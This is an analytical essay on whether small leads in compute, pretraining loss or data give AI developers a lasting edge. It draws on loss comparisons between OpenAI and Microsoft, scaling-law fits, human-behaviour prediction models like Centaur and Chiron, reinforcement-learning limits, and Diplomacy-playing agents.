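Comparing calendar dates leads to a similar answer. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute* reports that OpenAI's nickname for the model behind GPT-5.6 is Spud, and *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) dates Spud to around March 2026. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft pretrained its model over 38 days in August and September. Microsoft therefore reached roughly Spud's level about six months after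 OpenAI did.

The compute gap is near the upper end of what counts as small here. If half of Microsoft's loss of 0.819 is reducible, lowering it to 0.76 would take about 2.7 times as much effective compute. It would take nearly five times as much if only a third is reducible, and 1.6 times as much if all of it is. So if loss is what makes the difference, a roughly threefold edge in effective compute may separate a model that solves open problems in mathematics from one that does not.

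Microsoft also shows how quickly a rival can erase an advantage of that size. Mint reports that Suleyman told employees in October that Microsoft had used a quarter of the compute OpenAI needed for the model behind GPT-5.6. That fourfold saving is larger than any compute lead among the five big American developers. But Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032, and Suleyman's comparison drew on technical information about OpenAI's models. A company without that access would probably have needed more compute, more time or both.

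The gap to OpenAI's best model is larger than these figures show. OpenAI's chart ends with an unreleased model from November 2026, and thezvi notes a further drop in loss between GPT-6.2 and that model. Anthropic's loss chart also includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Outsiders who compare only released models can therefore misjudge both who is ahead and by how much.

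### Reasons to distrust the loss figures

The acceleration may be a one-time burst. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, on chips it already had. OpenAI partly agrees. It attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in smaller part to AI automating the work. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, perhaps because its loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat. If OpenAI was catching up on delayed progress, the normal pace is slower than 0.156 a year, and a gap of 0.059 will usually represent more than four and a half months of progress.

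The philosopher Toby Ord fears that the shape of OpenAI's chart may also be partly an artifact of measurement. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. It also switched tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the new one has about twice as many different tokens. A larger vocabulary lets each token cover more text, which makes each token harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for the switch, the chart understates its progress in those years and exaggerates the later acceleration. thezvi doubts that the shape is an artifact but considers it possible.

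The comparison with Microsoft avoids the tokenizer problem because both companies use the same tokenizer, but it still tests models on OpenAI's own code. If OpenAI trains its models on other code written by the same engineers, those models have an advantage on this test that they would not have on most other text.

A more serious problem is that loss measures only pretraining. GPT-4o and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, have almost the same loss as o3, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index against o3's 149, according to IT之家. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning. A rival slightly behind in loss could have made up the gap many times over by being first to train its model to reason. Microsoft had not finished the later training when it announced its pretrained model in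 October, so the figure of 0.819 is little guide to how the finished product will compare.

Later training may also explain why neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows the acceleration in early 2026. In a research note of December 5, three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance by reasoning at length before they answer. Improving this ability can raise test scores while barely changing loss. Techkoll reports that METR presents this only as a possible explanation.

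thezvi accepts that the mathematical results began with the model at a loss of 0.76, but not that the lower loss produced them, since nearly everything about these models improves over time. Better reinforcement learning or longer reasoning could have made the difference. Microsoft may provide a test. If it trains its model well and the model starts solving open problems at a loss of 0.819, then 0.76 was not the threshold. If the model fails, the case for a threshold is stronger, but Microsoft's later training could also explain the failure.

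### Contests

A small difference in ability can decide which developer wins even if it barely affects how well a model does its work. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best. Two models can converge toward the same score while the slightly better one wins every such contract. Fogelson and colleagues' theorems do not cover these cases, because each developer's reward depends on its rival's model as well as its own.

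The value of a small lead depends partly on whether buyers can tell which model is better. Suppose the rival's model fails at 10 percent of tasks and the leader's at 9.7 percent. A buyer who tries each model on 1,000 tasks will pick the leader's only about 58 percent of the time. With 100,000 tasks, the figure is 98 percent. A small lead is therefore worth more where buyers can measure performance precisely, and less where they judge by reputation or a short trial.

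In games such as chess, researchers often measure skill by results against opponents. They give each player a strength *s*, so that player 1 beats player 2 with probability *s*₁ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂), as in a lottery where each player holds *s* tickets. Studies of several board games have found that strength grows as a power of training compute. If strength were proportional to compute, a player with 20 percent more compute than its opponent would win about 55 percent of games.

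The stronger player's odds improve when many games decide the outcome. The same player would win the majority of 101 games 82 percent of the time, and the majority of 1,001 games 99.8 percent of the time. A small edge could therefore be nearly decisive in something like financial trading, where two AI systems might compete thousands of times a day, but it would matter little in a single confrontation. The calculation assumes that the games are independent and that the weaker player does not improve between them, but a losing competitor has a strong incentive to learn from its losses.

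Games can also have ceilings. Gundlach and colleagues note that extra compute may stop helping as both players approach perfect play, and in games that allow draws, the stronger player may find it increasingly hard to win. Open-ended contests, such as attacking and defending computer networks, might not have a ceiling that anyone is close to reaching. An attacker looks for situations the defender has not prepared for, so a small gap in average ability could still be enough to win.

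*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. More developers can afford to reach any given level of performance (the "access effect"), and each developer gets more performance from its existing budget (the "performance effect"). The developer with the most compute therefore tends to reach new abilities first, even as the old ones become common. Chess programs show both effects. A cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so more computing power is no use for beating people, though it is still needed to win a tournament against other chess programs.

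## Data for modelling human behaviour

Two developers with the same number of chips can build different models if one of them has better data. Most pretraining data record human behaviour, usually what people wrote and less often what they chose, bought or clicked on.

A model learns from such a record by guessing how it continues. Given the words "I'm sorry I missed your", it might assign a probability of 30 percent to "call" and 10 percent to "birthday". The training software checks which word the writer used and adjusts the model's parameters to make that word slightly more probable. Every token in the data provides a training signal like this.

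During pretraining, the model predicts text that existed before training started. It takes no actions, such as messaging someone and seeing the reply, and its guesses don't change the text. A developer can therefore collect and clean its pretraining data in advance, and so can its rivals.

### What 20 percent more data buys

The scaling law for compute has a fuller version that separates the size of the model from the amount of data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of DeepMind's training runs from a published chart and fitted this formula to them:

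loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / *N*^0.3478 + 2085.43 / *D*^0.3658

*N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of training tokens. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.041 and the data term is 0.037. Raising *D* to 12 trillion lowers the data term by 6.5 percent, which cuts the reducible loss by 3 percent. Using 20 percent more compute would reduce it by about the same amount.

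But the developer needs 20 percent more compute to train on the extra tokens. Without that compute, it would have to shrink the model, and by this formula that would lose slightly more than the extra data gained. More text of the same quality therefore helps only a developer that has more compute than it can use on its existing text.

The exponent in the data term is uncertain. DeepMind's original value was 0.2849, which Besiroglu and colleagues trace to a fitting procedure that stopped too early. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gets 0.44 to 0.46 from a similar reconstruction. For exponents between 0.2849 and 0.46, 20 percent more data lowers the data term by 5 to 8 percent. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula. On one set of training runs, its error when extrapolating to more data is less than half that of the Chinchilla formula, but it is hardly more accurate far outside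 the range of those runs.

Data quality matters much more than a 20 percent difference in quantity. In *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, Idahl cites six- to ninefold efficiency gains from selecting, filtering and generating data. Two leading companies won't differ by nearly that much, because both already filter their data. Still, a developer with a somewhat better filter could easily cancel a rival's 20 percent lead in compute.

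Idahl also argues that good data outlast the models trained on them. A model is often out of date within months, but its developer can reuse the dataset for the next one. That is a reason to expect a data lead to last longer than the lead from one large training run.

Public data also improve. Patel and Han measured a 12-fold gain from better data between 2019 and 2025, all of it from datasets that anyone could download. That is about 1.5-fold a year, so a private dataset 20 percent better than the best public one would keep its advantage for a little over five months.

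### The supply of human text

In June 2024, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, or some 240 trillion English words, with a 90 percent range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. The estimate counts the stock as effectively two to five times larger because models can keep learning from the same text over several passes. They gave an 80 percent chance that developers would reach the point of using all of it between 2026 and 2032.

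Some developers may not be close to running out of text. A training run of 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, uses its compute most efficiently with about 18 trillion tokens, or 6 percent of the stock. Developers often train a smaller model on more text because small models are cheaper to run. With ten times as many tokens per parameter, as Meta used for Llama 3 70B, a run with the same compute needs about 58 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the stock.

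Forecasts of a data shortage have been wrong before. In 2022 the same group expected developers to run out of high-quality text by 2024. Researchers later found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than books and scientific papers, and there are far more of them.

A developer that runs out of public text can keep training larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before progress levels off. The limit on public text is the same for everyone, so the company with the most compute reaches it first and then gains less from each additional chip.

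Synthetic data, which models generate, could ease the limit. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought it helped reliably only in narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. More recently, *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* reports that a project called BeyondWeb made training 7.7 times as fast by having a model rephrase web pages. Rephrasing makes existing information easier to learn, but it can't add information about how people behave in situations that nobody recorded.

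### A model trained on ten million choices

Centaur, a model of how people behave in psychology experiments, shows what records of behaviour can add. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues gathered data from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10.7 million choices. They rewrote each session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. Then they trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict the key presses. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained a small add-on, equal to 0.15 percent of the model's size. This took about five days on a single chip.

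The researchers trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its loss was 0.44 per choice, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for the specialized models psychologists had built for particular experiments. Centaur therefore typically gave a probability of 64 percent to the choice a person actually made, and Llama gave 56 percent. Centaur also had a lower loss than Llama on tasks that were not in its training data: a familiar game with a new story (0.51 against 0.63), a gambling game with three options (0.42 against 0.62) and a test of logical reasoning (1.65 against 1.92).

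Five days on one chip is very little compute, so the improvement came from having the right data. The data gave nobody a lasting lead, because Binz and colleagues released them. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. One with 0.6 billion parameters predicted new participants' behaviour as well as their reproduction of Centaur did.

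Oh and Gobet also measured the value of adding more participants. Over four successive doublings of the training data, their largest model's loss fell by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. At the last rate, 20 percent more participants would lower the loss by 0.002, which would raise the probability of the right choice by about a tenth of a percentage point. They kept all 160 experiments in every version of the data, so they couldn't measure the value of new kinds of experiment, which they suspect is greater.

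Compute mattered more in unfamiliar situations. On new participants in the old experiments, the losses of eight comparable models differed by at most 0.028. On 18 new experiments, the losses differed by up to 0.244, and larger models had a clear advantage. A developer with more compute could therefore still predict people better in situations where nobody has the relevant data.

Critics doubt that Centaur has learned much about people. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for four tasks on which it did especially well with an instruction to always choose the letter J. Centaur should then have predicted J every time, but it still predicted human choices better than the specialized models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the earlier choices, it still outperformed them on two. They conclude that Centaur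 relies on superficial patterns in the data.

Oh and Gobet ran similar tests on their own models, using 27 experiments. Removing the instructions did little harm to the models' performance, but hiding what participants saw and how their choices turned out made the models perform worse than chance. Shortcuts may explain the results on some tasks, but they don't explain the average result across tasks.

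Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times very different from people's. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, see it as a step toward a model of behaviour without cognition. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that it does one task, finishing stories about experiments, rather than 160 different ones. These are serious objections to Centaur as psychology, but they matter less to a developer that only wants accurate forecasts of what people will do.

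### Predicting particular people

How well a model forecasts an individual's behaviour depends on the kind of information it has about them. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Telling a model a participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available, made almost no difference to how well it predicted that person's responses.

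A person's earlier choices are more informative than demographic details. In *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, Aguiar (2026) had a model predict people's choices in one area, such as risk, from their choices in others, such as saving or sharing money. This worked better than guessing the typical answer, and the advantage disappeared when he shuffled the choices between people. This is compatible with Binz and colleagues' result, because the models they tested could already see each participant's earlier responses in the session, and demographic details may have added little to those.

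Interviews help too. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a project that gave models long interviews with real people, then asked the models to answer survey questions as those people would. The researchers divided each model's accuracy by how consistently the person repeated their own answers two weeks later, so a score of 1 means the model matched the person's answers as well as the person did when asked again. The models scored 0.83 with interviews and 0.74 with only demographic details. They scored only 0.66 on economic games, in which people had to act rather than give opinions.

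*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds that when models predict personality from a person's writing, their predictions often stay close to the population average. This keeps their errors low, so a good average score can hide a failure to tell people apart.

The strongest recent result comes from a university rather than an AI company. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained on questionnaires, personal writing, online posts and experiments. Across 29 kinds of behaviour, its mean accuracy in predicting individuals was 0.504, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose models. The researchers could not access many of the original records because of privacy rules, so they generated artificial respondents whose answers matched the averages and spreads in published studies. They released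 the model, code and data.

General-purpose models may be bad at predicting human behaviour partly because companies train them to be useful. Binz and colleagues found that training a pretrained model to follow instructions or to reason made it worse at predicting people, and that this effect was larger in newer models. So the company with the most helpful assistant doesn't necessarily have the best model of human behaviour, although it could build one from the same pretrained model if it had the right data.

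### What only one company has

The largest records of human behaviour are private. AI companies have their users' chats, Google has YouTube, Meta has Facebook and Instagram, and SpaceXAI has X. Villalobos and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to train on private messages at scale, because of legal problems and because the messages are split among competing companies. According to *Synthetic Personalities*, nobody has published simulations of individuals built from the customer records that companies routinely collect. Outsiders therefore don't know how much these records would improve predictions.

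There is a good argument that private data could help a lot. In Oh and Gobet's experiments, training on the behavioural data lowered the loss by 0.188 on average, while making the model 23 times as large lowered it by only 0.019. If one company had the only records of some important kind of behaviour, a rival would struggle to make up for that with more chips. But private data are worth much less if they are treated simply as more text. Adding two trillion private tokens to ten trillion public ones would lower the reducible loss by 3 percent, as in the earlier example, which is worth about a month.

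There is little sign that owning data on human behaviour has given companies a general advantage. Meta has some of the richest data on social life anywhere but has never had a leading general-purpose model. xAI, as it was then known, had the posts on X, but reviewers didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than its competitors. Anthropic owns no social network or video platform but was among the leaders throughout 2026.

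The best evidence that video data helps is weak. Google, which owns YouTube, briefly had the top-scoring model in late 2025, but OpenAI overtook it in December without owning anything similar. All these comparisons concern general ability. Meta's data may well make it the best at predicting what its own users will click on, which tests of coding or mathematics wouldn't measure.

Data that companies pay for have a clearer effect. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI couldn't simply scale up post-training on GPT-4.5, partly because good post-training data take time to design and collect. A shortage of the right data can therefore hold back a company that has plenty of chips.

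Rivals can buy such data too. Mercor sells data from paid experts, and a headline in The Information reads *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies*. A supplier that sells to several large AI companies is unlikely to give any one of them an exclusive advantage for long. The company that first works out what to order still gets a head start, which lasts until its rivals have ordered and received the same kind of data.

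### Does predicting people mean outsmarting them?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model trained on human text need not stop improving at about the level of the people who wrote it, because text can be harder to predict than to write. For example, anyone can multiply two prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model has to factor the number, which is much harder. Similarly, scientists write down results they have already seen, while a model has to predict them.

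A person needs no skill to make a slip, but a model needs a lot of information about how that person thinks to predict that particular slip. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting human text is harder than being human. If so, models could keep gaining new abilities from better prediction long after they had passed the human level.

Some readers objected that the difficulty of a task depends on how well one has to do it. Predicting text well enough to pass for a person is easier than predicting it perfectly, and no real model comes close to perfection. Training does continue to reward better predictions after a model reaches human level, and several of the critics accept this weaker claim. But the reward may not be large enough, or the model big enough, for the model to learn to factor large numbers.

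A model can also predict human text well and still be wrong. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers warned that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy. Where people usually make a mistake, a model gets a lower loss by predicting the mistake.

Another reply to Yudkowsky is that a model can be good at predicting people without being good at getting them to do what it wants. *Janus Simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an agent as an AI that pursues a built-in goal. The pseudonymous writer janus sees a model trained only to predict as a simulator, which continues a text as its author might have. Such a model may be able to play a brilliant negotiator without having any goal of its own. But the training method doesn't determine what the trained model can do. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job,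 Not Its Species* (2026), from the same blog, points out that people are also predictors on one level, since their brains constantly predict what they will sense next.

Experiments with Centaur support the distinction between predicting and acting. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) uses a game with two slot machines, one paying out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. After 50 rounds the odds swap. Assuming that players will repeat their last choice predicts most choices correctly, because players rarely switch, but a player who always repeated their last choice would stay with the worse machine after the swap.

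Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted the choices of a standard model of human learning better than Llama did, but when it played the game itself, it adapted less to the swap than Llama, and in some runs it never switched. In another gambling game, people explore more when they have more rounds left, but Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur didn't. Its developers had reported that it explored much like people in the same game and earned about as many points, so how human its behaviour looks depends a lot on which features one checks.

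A developer could still use a good predictor to influence people. The developer could draft a hundred messages, have the model estimate how people would react to each, and send the one predicted to work best. That requires accurate estimates of the differences between messages. When Ye and colleagues simulated experiments, Chiron's average error in the size of an effect was 0.22 standard deviations, while leading general-purpose models were off by 1.25 to 3.9. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small. Chiron could probably tell a very persuasive message from a useless one, but it couldn't reliably pick the better of two good ones. A rival without such a model could usually detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations by trying each message on about 400 real people.

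## Data for strategic action

Winning an election or taking over a market requires strategic action, which means choosing steps toward a distant goal while other people respond. A strategist has to predict what those people will do, and records of human behaviour help with that. But it also needs to know what its own actions will cause, which is hard to learn from what other people did.

A salesman's emails might show that he offered a customer a 10 percent discount and she accepted. They don't show whether 5 percent would have been enough, because he never offered it. A model trained on the emails can predict his next discount, including the ones that are too generous. To learn whether a smaller discount would work, the model has to offer one and see how the customer responds.

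Records can also mislead a model about causes. If the salesman gives discounts mainly to customers who are about to leave, discounts and lost customers will appear together in his records, and a model may wrongly infer that discounts drive customers away.

Data on long plans is even harder to get, because hardly anyone records the plans together with their outcomes. A company's files may contain budgets and minutes but rarely the options its founders rejected, and nobody can look up how those would have turned out. The result of a plan may come ten years later, when luck and competitors have influenced it as much as the plan has.

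### One bit at the end

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own actions. The model attempts each task many times, and each attempt, called an episode, may contain 100,000 tokens of reasoning and commands. A grader scores each episode, often only as pass or fail. Training then makes the tokens in the better episodes more likely and those in the worse episodes less likely. The updated model tries again, which produces new data.

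The score doesn't show which of the 100,000 tokens mattered. If the model spent an hour on a pointless detour and then completed the task, training rewards the detour too. Such accidents average out only over many episodes.

If the model passes with probability *p*, the result of an episode carries

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits of information.

A pass/fail result carries on average at most one bit of information, when the pass rate *p* is one half. The average falls to 0.47 bits at a 10 percent pass rate and 0.08 bits at 1 percent. The model learns nothing from a task it always fails, however long the episode lasts.

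Pretraining provides far more information than reinforcement learning (RL). In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord puts the upper limit at about 16 bits per token, or about 11 for a model that already knows how common each token is. A good model learns less because it can guess most of the text. With a loss of 0.8, the average token carries about 1.15 bits of surprise, so 100,000 tokens of text contain about 115,000 bits, while an RL episode of the same length yields at most one.

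Episodes also use chips less efficiently. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains that a model can process an existing text all at once but has to write an episode one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory.

Counting bits exaggerates the problem, though. Most of the bits in a text concern the writer's choice of words, and one bit about whether a plan worked can be more useful than thousands of those. Reinforcement learning also starts from a pretrained model that can already do much of the task. OpenAI's o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss, so reinforcement learning works.

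Reinforcement learning may still need a lot of compute for each further gain. Ord estimates that matching the improvement from 100 times more compute at the time of use would take 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning. If the same relation holds for small differences, a rival could cancel a developer's 20 percent lead in reinforcement learning compute by letting its own finished model think about 10 percent longer, which would make each answer slightly more expensive. Epoch AI objects in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data behind Ord's estimate are thin, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

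### A minute and a month

How long a task lasts affects how much practice a developer can afford. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, called the relevant quantity the effective horizon length. It is the amount of experience a model needs, on average, to tell whether a small change to it made its performance better or worse. Her formula for the compute needed to train a model was

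training compute = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

*F* is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, *H* is the horizon length in seconds and *P* is the number of parameters. The model needs *K* × *P*^α horizons' worth of experience. Cotra used 1,700 for *K* and 0.8 for α.

She applied the formula to a model that learns an unfamiliar video game in an hour, as a person might. Such a model, with 3 billion parameters and 10^11 operations per second, would need about 65 billion hours of experience and 2 × 10^25 operations. The table extends her example to a minute and a working month of 167 hours. Its last column is a separate illustration in which a million copies of a model, working at human speed, share a billion attempts.

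| Length of task | Training compute by Cotra's formula | Time for a billion attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 4 × 10^23 operations | 17 hours |
| One hour | 2 × 10^25 operations | 6 weeks |
| One working month | 4 × 10^27 operations | 19 years |

A month-long task needs 10,000 times as much compute as a one-minute task. A developer with 20 percent more compute than its rival can lengthen its practice tasks by 20 percent, from a minute to 72 seconds or from a month to about five weeks.

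AI can work much faster than people, so the times in the last column are too long for tasks done entirely on a computer. But customers, voters and opposing generals respond at human speed, so even a faster model has to wait for them.

Cotra thought horizons from one second to several years were plausible for transformative AI, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. She also described ways to shorten them. An experienced person can approve of a good first step without waiting for the outcome, much as parents praise children for brushing their teeth. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some long-term behaviour is simple, so a model needs few long episodes to learn it.

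OpenAI's program for the video game Dota used a shortened horizon of about two minutes and still beat people, although a typical game takes about 20 minutes. According to Cotra, its excellent fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy over the whole game. It had practised for the equivalent of 7,000 years, while a professional needs a few years. A developer can therefore win a strategic contest without a good strategist if tactics matter enough.

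Cotra's 2020 forecast is now mostly of historical interest. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a later finding that it underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. The comparison between short and long tasks doesn't depend on that error.

### What self-play cannot teach

In some contests a model can generate all the experience it needs by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi this way, without data from human games. A balanced two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has a strategy that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent's habits. Self-play can in principle find this strategy with enough compute.

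In the board game Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time. An attack often needs the support of another player's unit, and the support order must match the attack order exactly, so players have to cooperate even though only one can win. If nobody wins outright, each player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Seven equally good players would average 14.3 percent each.

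Early programs relied on games played by people. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a program on more than 150,000 of these games and then had it practise against itself. They used the version of Diplomacy without messages, in which players can signal only through their moves.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, without human data, starting from random play. One neural network suggested promising orders and another estimated how good the resulting position was. DORA then searched for a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own strategy, played accordingly, and trained both networks on the results.

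In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA averaged a score of 78 percent against some of the best human players, after a correction for luck. In the full seven-player game, one DORA did badly against six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games, scoring 11.0 percent. One SearchBot did even worse against six DORAs, scoring 1.1 percent, so DORA had learned to play well with copies of itself.

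The trouble was that DORA had settled on conventions that people don't use. Two allies may do equally well whichever one attacks and whichever supports, but only if both expect the same arrangement, much as drivers can keep left or right as long as everyone agrees. When Bakhtin and colleagues trained a second DORA from a different random start, each version scored only 3 to 8 percent among six copies of the other. More self-play would not have fixed this, because an agent can't learn from the rules which conventions people prefer.

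Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, put the human data back. Their agent, Diplodocus, maximized

expected score − λ × *D*(π, τ)

Here π is the agent's way of playing, τ is a model's imitation of human play, and *D* measures how far π is from τ. A large λ makes the agent play like a person, while a small λ lets it focus more on scoring points. Diplodocus trained with a mixture of large and small values to represent different types of player. In matches, it modelled the other players as playing more like typical people than it did.

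The two versions of Diplodocus, which combined imitation of people with practice, scored 28 and 29 percent in a mixed population of agents. DORA, which only practised, scored 13 percent, and an older agent that only imitated people scored 6 percent. Imitation and practice were each much less useful alone than together.

Bakhtin and colleagues ran 200 games with 62 people, each game with one agent and six people. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 27 and 26 percent on average, and DORA scored 13 percent. The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but it was clearly better than DORA.

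Cicero also had to negotiate. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, trained it on records of 125,261 games and 12.9 million messages between players. Cicero predicted what each player would do and chose a plan. A language model then wrote messages to fit the plan, and filters removed those that made no sense or revealed too much. Over 40 games in an online league in 2022, Cicero's average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10 percent of players who had played more than one game.

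| Agent | Training data | Opponents | Agent's score | Score if all were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Self-play | One leading human player | 78% | 50% |
| DORA | Self-play | Six copies of SearchBot | 11.0% | 14.3% |
| DORA | Self-play | Six people | 13% | 14.3% |
| Diplodocus (better version) | Human games, self-play | Six people | 27% | 14.3% |
| Cicero | Human games and messages, self-play | Six people, with negotiation | 25.8% | 14.3% |

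Self-play can work in games with several players. It was enough for superhuman play in six-player poker, though Bakhtin and colleagues suggest this may be because poker offers few chances to cooperate. Although Cicero succeeded at Diplomacy, it chose its messages based only on the current turn's moves and did not account for how they might affect a relationship later in the game. Managing those later effects is a large part of diplomacy outside the board game.

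Developers have since moved from special-purpose agents to general language models, but they train them in a similar order, first by imitation and then by practice. When software can check the result, as in programming and much of mathematics, practice can take performance far beyond human examples, as it did in chess. If success depends on other people, practice has to include those people or a good imitation of them.

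### Turning compute into data

Self-play seems to give the company with the most chips the most data as well. In a game like chess, a company with 20 percent more compute can generate 20 percent more games, without needing anyone's permission. But a rival can generate the same kind of games, so the data lead is no larger than the compute lead.

A better model may learn slightly more from each attempt. Suppose the leader's model has 2.8 percent less reducible loss than its rival's, mistakes are independent, and the rival's model solves a type of task once in 100 attempts. The leader's model then solves it 1.14 times in 100. If the leader also makes 20 percent more attempts, it collects 37 percent more successful examples than the rival. On tasks that the rival's model solves once in 10,000 attempts, the leader collects 55 percent more.

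A small lead can grow a little on tasks that models can barely do. The effect is weak because both developers will do most of their training on easier tasks, which yield more information per attempt. The rival can also make a hard task easier by splitting it into parts or giving the model hints.

More self-play can even hurt an agent's performance when people are involved. Bakhtin and colleagues found that agents without a human model became worse at predicting human moves as they kept training. A company that spent its extra compute on this kind of self-play would get better at games among copies of its own agent, but it needs to win a contest that involves people.

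A rival can also practise against the leader's agent. Bakhtin and colleagues trained programs solely to beat the two-player DORA, which was better than top human players. One that could only play against DORA won 77 percent of the time, and another that started from copies of DORA's networks won up to 90.5 percent. If strategic agents remain this exploitable, a leader that releases one may have to keep changing it to stay ahead of competitors who train against it.

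### Records of real work

AI companies now sell agents that write software and do office work. An agent takes an action, sees an error message or an angry reply, and tries something else. Records of these attempts show the consequences of the model's own actions. The company with the most customers gets the most of these records, and rivals can't download them.

The records could be valuable because real work differs so much from benchmark tasks. *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. The models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmark scores were 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

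Part of that gap arises because benchmark times come from generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the particular field may work up to ten times faster. But a real difference seems to remain, and the failures behind it provide the experience that a model needs and benchmarks don't supply.

A lead in customers still matters less than one might expect. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new way of handling a task raises the success rate from 50 to 52 percent. By the usual statistical standards, it needs to try the old and new methods about 10,000 times each. For common tasks, both the leader and a rival with slightly fewer customers can do that in a day.

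The difference matters more for rare tasks. If the leader's agents handle 1,000 cases a month, the comparison takes 20 months. A rival with a sixth fewer cases needs 24. That four-month lead is longer than the lead of about one month from a 20 percent edge in compute, but both companies will have replaced their models several times before they finish the comparison.

Many records also have no reliable score. A customer may accept a business plan, discover a year later that it was bad, and never tell the company whose agent wrote it. Contracts and privacy rules can also keep a developer from using its customers' records. Its own staff's work is easier to use, but every large AI company has this source of data.

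Some records go out of date quickly because opponents adapt. The Modern War Institute argues that war keeps changing, so AI without timely reports from the field will solve the wrong problems. It compares this with the Second World War, when engineers changed an aircraft's engine after pilots reported its deficiencies. A company or army with agents already in the field has the newest reports, but a competitor that enters later doesn't need to collect all the old ones.

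### Strategy without a simulator

No program can simulate an election or a war accurately enough for a model to practise on it the way AlphaZero practised chess. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* points out that an AI in a data centre can't found a company or fight a war a billion times a day. Even playing a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours.

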